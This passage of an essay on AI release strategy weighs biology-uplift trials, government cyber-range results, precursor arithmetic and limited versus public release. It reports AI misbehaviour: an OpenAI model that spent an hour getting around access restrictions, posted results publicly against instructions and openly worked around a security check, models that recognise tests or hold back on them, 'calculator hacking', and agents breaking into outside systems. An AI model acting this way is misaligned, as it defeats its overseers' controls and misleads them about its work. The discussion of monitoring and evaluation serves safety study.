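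The largest public experiment on the laboratory work is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

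Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

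Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

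Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with language models also got further through the procedures, and they had a higher completion rate than people without them on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

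A modest advantage at each step could matter a great deal if it compounded. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five independent steps completes all five about 3% of the time. Raising each chance to 70%, a 1.4-fold improvement, increases this to 17%. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial. The estimated improvement for the core sequence as a whole was about 1.3-fold, though the interval again ran from less than one to more than two.

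Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial is weak evidence that models offered no help. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. But attackers might practise for longer, use better tools or have more training than the participants. The researchers warned against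 treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, published less than ten months after the trial ended, is much less reassuring. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as crossing the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

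The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

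In another trial, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model favoured overcomplicated designs, gave overoptimistic plans and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

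The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues measured how well novices did hands-on work using models from mid-2025. Anthropic had experts judge what trained people could produce in writing with a newer and stronger model. Expertise seems to matter in both, since experts can spot a model's errors and ask better questions. If so, the people most able to misuse the newest models are few, well funded and skilled, like those in the last row of the table above. That lowers the rate of serious attempts but also makes each attempt more likely to succeed and harder to detect.

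### Abilities the developer doesn't know about

Anthropic discovered all this before it released Fable 5, because it had tested whether the model could help with weapons. The ability may be dangerous on first use, but Anthropic had foreseen it. The second premise holds only if the developer doesn't test for a catastrophic ability, or tests for it and misses it.

Tests before release could well miss such an ability. OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic without discovering how much better the model did when someone led it through a problem step by step. For most of its trials with people, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5 that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version sometimes considered refusing harmful biology tasks or doing less than its best on them, though the company thought this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. Anthropic also expected better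 prompting and tools to reduce some of the model's weaknesses, including invented citations. An attacker with months to work might therefore get more out of the model than a panel did in a few days. In September 2026 Anthropic placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, between the same two thresholds, again "with some uncertainty".

Wentworth illustrated the other possibility with a story. Someone asks a future model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and the user posts it online. Nobody thinks to ask the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking would have revealed that it could, but by the time somebody works this out, the plans have spread widely.

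In this story, millions of people could run the generator for years without seeing anything wrong, because the danger lies in a use that none of them has tried. Wentworth compares this to leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's minds. The damage became apparent only after decades of large-scale use, too late to protect the people who had already breathed the fumes.

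A developer can guard against some unknown abilities by blocking a whole subject. Fable 5 has filters that redirect requests for frontier biological research to an older model. These filters cover abilities in biology that nobody has discovered yet, but they also redirect biologists with harmless requests. Such filters can still fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with the filters for hacking, and a developer cannot block a subject it has not thought of.

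### When a limited release should come first

If a catastrophic ability is possible but unlikely, the developer has to decide whether a period of limited release is worth the wait. Let d be the chance that the model has such an ability and that the developer's tests have missed it. Let q be the share of such abilities that a limited stage would catch, L the expected loss if the ability reaches the public, and C the cost of the delay. Going straight to public release has an expected loss of

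d × L

With a limited stage first, the expected loss falls to the part that the stage misses, but the developer and the public pay for the delay:

d × (1 − q) × L + C

The limited stage is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

d × q × L > C

L has to account for everything that could keep an ability from leading to a catastrophe. Suppose an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, and there would be a 2% chance of somebody carrying it out successfully if the ability became public. L is then $200 billion. If d is one in 1,000 and q is one half, the limited stage is worth $100 million. At $20 million a week, a four-week stage would be worthwhile, but a six-week stage would not.

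These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If d were one in 10,000, the same stage would be worth only $10 million, enough to justify half a week's delay. Nobody can currently estimate d to within a factor of ten, but the developer can still calculate how large d would have to be for the delay to pay for itself. In this example, a four-week stage costs $80 million and breaks even when d is one in 1,250.

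Each extra week of the stage also adds less to q. If the first week would catch 30% of such abilities, it is worth $60 million. If the fourth would catch only another 5%, it is worth $10 million but costs $20 million, so the developer should stop after the third week or change its methods.

The formula is of little use when the possible loss is human extinction. If L is unlimited, any value of d above zero justifies any delay, so the developer can't use the formula to decide when to release. Bostrom noted that counting future generations multiplies the loss by a further factor that depends on how much one discounts benefits in the distant future. People who disagree about that factor may disagree about release even if they accept the same evidence about the model.

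They may also disagree because different people bear the losses. The developer loses revenue during a delay, while most of L falls on the public. Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as a global public good, which markets may undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. A developer that counts only its own losses will use a smaller L and therefore choose a shorter limited stage than the public would want.

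If a system behaves well until nobody can correct it, q is close to zero. Invited testers would see the same good behaviour as everyone else, so a longer stage would not help much. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it might expose a problem while people could still fix it. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 used interpretability methods to look for signs of test awareness that were absent from the model's written reasoning. These methods are at an early stage, but they do not depend on the system misbehaving first.

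## Do dangerous abilities appear first in a mild form?

The objection to gradual release holds only if nothing reveals a dangerous ability before its first serious use. Defenders of gradual release reply that this should be rare. If AI improves continuously and developers release models often, each model is only slightly stronger than the last. A model that can do something terrible will then usually follow one that could do it only badly or in part, and people can deal with the weaker ability while that is still easy.

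OpenAI's 2025 statement contrasts two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems solve toy problems until one system suddenly changes everything. Developers can prepare for that moment only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. In a "continuous" world, the first artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of what people can) is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI believes we live in the continuous world, and it considers this steady progress an advantage for safety because people encounter each improvement in turn.

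One argument against withholding models is that if a developer keeps improving them for a year before release, the public meets a whole year of progress at once.

### How much stronger each release is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of ability. The best score on it has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. If that rate is steady, a developer that releases a model every two months adds about 2.5 points each time, while one that releases every year adds about 15.

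This is a good reason to examine new models often, but it doesn't require releasing them to the public. A developer that releases one model a year can still have its own staff examine a new version every two months. If it stops training as well as releasing, the gap between its own models doesn't grow. Withholding models makes the change more abrupt for everyone outside the company, so gradual release may still be better for giving society time to adapt, but the developer may learn just as much either way.

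Frequent releases also don't help a developer learn about a precursor and defend against it any faster. If noticing the precursor, understanding it and building a defence takes six months, the best models will be 7.5 points stronger by then, whether they got there in one release or three. Releases may even speed up progress. Mowshowitz points out that competitors can copy or reverse-engineer a model once it is available, so a developer that releases models to keep the capability gaps between them small may end up making those gaps larger.

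### Why steady progress can produce a sudden ability

A smooth average can hide an ability that appears very quickly. This happens when a task has many steps and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. As with GPT-3's sums, a model that gets each step right with probability s completes all n steps with probability sⁿ. The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is s + s² + … + sⁿ. The results for a task of 32 steps are as follows.

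| Success at each step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a long task rises from 80% to 90%, its errors halve, but it still almost always fails to finish the task. At 98%, it finishes about half the time. Counting only finished tasks therefore shows little progress until a sudden jump, while counting correct steps shows a much steadier improvement. Stanford researchers used a similar measure when they gave models credit for each correct digit in an addition.

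Giving a model partial credit for partly completing a task helps people forecast an ability, but the harm from that ability can still jump even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. For example, a company usually loses much less when an attacker nearly takes over its network than when the attacker succeeds.

Mowshowitz mentions a related possibility, based on "o-ring" arguments, which are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. On this view, an AI system may not be very useful while a person still has to do part of the job, and removing the last need for that person is "a really big deal". An attacker whose model can handle 31 of an attack's 32 steps must find an expert for the remaining one. Once a model can do that step too, many more people may be able to carry out the attack.

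### A simulated attack on a company

The Last Ones, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), fits this arithmetic unusually well. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

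Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the attack and never finished it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

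A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two more results. A newer saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The new checkpoint also beat AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had beaten that network before. AISI remarked that a notable jump does not always require a new release. This makes it harder to control the size of each jump by choosing release dates.

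In July AISI ran the test again with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI (2026). Of the best two, one completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

The table below shows the success rate per step that would produce each of these averages, and how often a model with that rate should finish.

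| Model | Average steps | Completions the formula predicts | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The formula overestimates the models' success every time, probably because it treats all the steps as equally hard. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Models can also retry a step, so a failure in this test means getting stuck for good. Even so, the formula ranks the results correctly and suggests that a model averaging 16 steps was already close to finishing.

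The partial scores were therefore a usable warning of a complete attack. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, probably reached about step 11, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it got as far as GLM-5.2, an open model that averaged 11. An observer in February could have seen the average rise from 11 to 16 in about three months and expected a complete attack within the year.

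Anyone who waited for a completed attack would have had no warning. Opus 4.6's lack of completions was less reassuring than it looked, because a model that could finish the attack 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Kimi K3, with almost the same average, finished once. The difference between no completions and three could also be partly luck.

The scores were less useful for predicting timing. The first model to finish came only about two months after Opus 4.6. A company that responded to the warning in February and needed three months to rebuild its defences would still have been rebuilding them when that model arrived.

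The Last Ones is a limited test because it has deliberate weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI took the April result to mean that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but said it could not tell how the model would do against better-defended ones.

### Progress ahead of the forecasts

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, under AISI's standard conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

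In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at November's rate and 5.9-fold at February's, so a planner who relied on November's estimate would have underestimated it by a factor of two after twelve months, even if growth had stayed at February's rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. In May AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

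AISI's test also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its real time horizon could therefore have been far longer than AISI was able to measure. Testers can miss a precursor if their hardest tasks are only slightly beyond the abilities of the last model they tested.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the best earlier model was on trend and two months older, Mythos Preview made nine months of ordinary progress in one release. In that case, a developer that released models every two months in the hope of small, even gains would still have seen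 a large jump.

An attacker first has to discover a flaw in some software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's major advance was mostly in writing exploits, since earlier models were already very good at discovering flaws. In the heavily checked code of curl, a tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

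The ability to find flaws was thus visible before the more dangerous ability to break into systems. CAISI's results for Kimi K3 show the same pattern on a test that gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the leading models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Anyone who saw only the count of full successes would have missed Kimi K3's partial progress.

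After the spring results, AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, and nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

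On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity test in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the UK's AI minister said people had not expected a solution until the following year.

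A mistake in the test may explain part of the surprise. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI's researchers say that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

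But the mistake can't explain the whole record. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian account of AISI's announcement, reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout the year. AISI had some of the best information in the world about these precursors and still expected the next ability to appear later than it did.

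A network with no planned route also has no fixed list of steps, so it is harder to give partial credit for a failed attack. Other tests of the same two models show how much the measured improvement depends on the test. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave them 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On a separate set of tasks about evading detection, the two models scored 51% and 52%. The new model thus went from never succeeding to always succeeding on Zero Energy, improved greatly on the hacking challenges but left most unsolved, and barely changed in evasion. An index that averages these results would hide both the jump on Zero Energy and the lack of progress in evasion.

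Irregular's results also show that people are poor judges of what a model will find hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges Irregular had rated easy and 17% of those it had rated hard, though neither model solved any in the top category. Testers who expect a dangerous ability to appear only after abilities they consider easier may therefore watch for the wrong precursors.

Once a model passes a test every time, its success rate can't show further improvement, but time and cost still can. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while one by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

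### Whether the lessons carry over

Seeing a precursor is useful only if what people learn from it still holds for the stronger model. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" and warns against assuming "alignment by default", the hope that current training methods will keep producing systems that do what people intend.

Mowshowitz agrees that AI won't jump instantly from being of little use to improving itself. He disagrees with OpenAI about whether safety measures weaken as gradually as abilities grow. He expects sudden breaks, and he also thinks some trends in how models behave will reverse once the models are capable enough. If he is right, a long series of well-behaved models could make a developer more confident just before their behavior gets worse.

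Mowshowitz applies this to the practice of stacking several safeguards. Suppose each of four safeguards stops 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past them all. But he worries that a very capable system that can get around one safeguard can probably get around the others, because they take much the same skills to defeat. In the worst case, one attempt in ten gets through. He suggests counting the four as perhaps one extra chance. A developer that tested its safeguards only on weaker models could have seen one attempt in 10,000 succeed and still face one in ten from a more capable model.

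Nobody has observed a sudden break of the kind that Mowshowitz fears most, so his argument remains a forecast. The hacking results do support the more modest claim that an ability found in one model will usually be present in its successors, but an inability may disappear with the next release. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were real, for example, but they didn't predict how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

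Lessons about a model's surroundings seem to stay useful for longer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and expanded its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI could still apply these lessons to Astra, because isolation and good records help with any model that might try to escape.

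What one company learns may also not protect another company's models. Developers of closed models have learned to filter requests for help with hacking. But when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with open weights.

### Warnings that come in time

A precursor helps if somebody notices it, understands what it is likely to lead to and acts before the stronger version arrives. People noticed that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step, but for over a year few understood what this was likely to lead to or acted on it. AISI understood where scores on The Last Ones were heading, but not how fast.

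OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best example of a warning that led to action. In the summer of 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed development, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and tightened security around Astra before releasing it. AISI's later results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's judgement that Astra was at Critical. The Hugging Face break-in was a second reason for the pause, so it isn't clear that the early evidence alone would have led to it.

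The time to act is short and may be shrinking. AISI found in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can treat a new ability in a closed model as an early sign of the same ability in a model that anyone can download. Less than four months passed between Mythos Preview's first completion of The Last Ones and the release of Kimi K3. Haigh now advises organisations to find and fix flaws within hours rather than days. Most of his advice was not new, and a company that had put it off for years would need more than a few months' notice to carry it out.

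Some dangers may have no mild form to notice. If a system behaves well until nobody can correct it, its earlier versions would show no sign of the danger, and testers cannot measure partial progress toward an ability they haven't thought of. Continuity is most helpful for skills that people already fear and can break into parts, such as hacking. Even for these skills, the warnings came from government testers, a security company and OpenAI's own staff rather than from the public. The continuity argument is therefore a strong reason to examine each model closely before building the next, but a much weaker reason to release each model to everyone.

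## Could a limited release find the same things more safely?

The people who warned about AI's growing hacking skills in 2026 mostly worked on models not yet available to the public, or in tests that did not involve the public. Their success casts doubt on the last premise of the argument for public release, that a developer would learn less from narrower access. A developer can learn about a model in several ways before releasing it to everyone.

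| Step | Who takes part | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The developer's employees | Faults that appear in long, real work | Deliberate misuse, and the needs of people unlike the staff |
| Outside evaluation | Government institutes, security companies and research groups | Dangerous abilities that specialists know how to elicit | Abilities nobody thought to test, and behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
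| Replaying old conversations | Nobody new, since the model answers messages that people sent to an earlier one | How often known faults will occur in ordinary use, and fairly common new ones | Very rare faults, and requests that people will make only of a stronger model |
| Vetted customers | Organisations that the developer selects | What an ability can do in real products and systems | Criminal uses, and abilities outside the customers' line of work |

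### Staff use

Some OpenAI employees had early access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The problem, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), was that this model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and reported back.

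In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on an internal channel. The challenge's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its access to the outside world, then followed the challenge's instructions instead of OpenAI's. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check stopped it, it took several actions to avoid the check and said openly that this was their purpose. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so controls that approve or block single actions were a poor defence.

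OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. They then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

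OpenAI says this experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It fits the definition, although there was no public release. A limited group found behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, which counts against the premise that a developer needs the public to find such behaviour.

Testing exposed at least one of these failures, so the case doesn't clearly favour use over testing. The GitHub episode took place during an internal evaluation, and the attempt to obtain private solutions also seems to come from an automatically scored task. These tests were designed to measure something else and exposed the behaviour by accident. OpenAI did not say how many employees used the model or how much work they gave it, so outsiders can't estimate how rare the failures were.

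Limited access did not make the leak reversible either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked method was a clever way to train a small model, and nobody seems to have been harmed, but a dangerous discovery would have been just as hard to take back.

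Employees also know more about AI than most users do, and few of them would try to misuse a model as some of GPT-3's customers did.

### Models that recognise a test

Outside evaluators have skills that a developer's staff may lack, and they have less reason to hope for a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as additional evidence for claims about critical abilities and safeguards. But they may have very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model in February.

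According to a passage from Anthropic's safety report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought the results provided little evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. The problem extends beyond this model, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

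In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking it to sort records of its own work. It recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each of six groups of tests. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and these mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

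GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in a test, unprompted, 27% of the time in tests of whether it would secretly pursue its own aims, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The model seems to have recognised tests mainly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

This strengthens the case for observing models in real use, but not necessarily for a public release, because an employee's request for help with a broken program is real use too. Outsiders could observe such work if they had the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators" on roughly these terms. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything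 an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues also developed a way to use the public's messages without giving the public the new model. They call it deployment simulation, and it has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
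2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another model grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers that show each kind is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

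The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and left out business customers. They compared these with results from one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

For types of forbidden content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The standard test did so in seven of 13 (54%), close to chance. The simulation did better even though it used ordinary messages picked at random, while OpenAI had chosen the standard prompts for their ability to elicit bad responses.

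The simulation predicted exact rates less well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true figure. For GPT-5.4, the most recent model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, but they had adjusted their method after the model's release.

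Their worst forecast was for a fault they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had looked something up. They expected GPT-5.4 to do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software around the model and the real software. Engineers may be able to remove these differences.

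Calculator hacking is also the only evidence on whether the simulation can discover something unforeseen. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period. They later searched simulated answers from before the release and found that this search would have exposed the fault. The simulation has therefore been tested this way only once, and it succeeded on a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

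Rare disasters are much harder to find this way. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI itself recommends ordinary tests for rare but severe risks, and simulation for problems likely to turn up in everyday use. Old conversations also contain only what people thought to ask an old model, so they may include nothing that would bring out an ability new to its successor.

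AI agents pose another difficulty because they act on files, websites and other programs, so letting an unreleased agent repeat its work on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the rest of the computer system, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. They gave this model the original records, the code as it stood at the time and examples of how real programs had responded. A model asked to tell the real record from the imitation picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

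Replay depends on earlier releases because it uses messages that people have already written. Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but these came from people who had received free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. A company that had never released a chatbot to the public would have to use conversations from another company's users. Replay is therefore a reason to have released the previous model widely, and it also lets the developer learn the same things with less public exposure of the next one.

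### Selected customers

Anthropic chose a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) says Anthropic announced the Glasswing programme on 7 April, and lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the first partners. The partners were to use the model to find weaknesses in important software so that people could repair them. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available, and that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic therefore knew about the ability before the partners started work.

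Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

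Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human experts, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 had been fixed. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

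The partners learned how much a known ability could do in real software and how far repairs would fall behind, but they did not discover an unforeseen ability. Anthropic could hardly have learned this in a laboratory, because the delay in repairs depended on how other organisations work. If the release had been public, attackers could have searched the same software while most of the flaws were still unrepaired.

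Partners who look for flaws in their own products have a strong reason to report what they find, which avoids much of the detection delay. But most of them were doing the same kind of work. If Mythos Preview had also been unexpectedly good at manipulating people, companies using it to scan code would probably have missed that. Adding similar companies doesn't help much. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements, but the programme's purpose remained the same.

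OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but restricted its strongest hacking functions to a small group of customers. This is a sensible compromise if the developer knows which abilities are dangerous. The public may still discover unforeseen abilities in the rest of the model, but only the people with fuller access can find out how far its hacking skills extend.

### When private tests harm outsiders

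A model in limited release can still affect people who aren't allowed to use it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four cases from 2026 in which models broke into other organisations' systems.

| Developer | Announced or reported | What its models did | How the case came to light |
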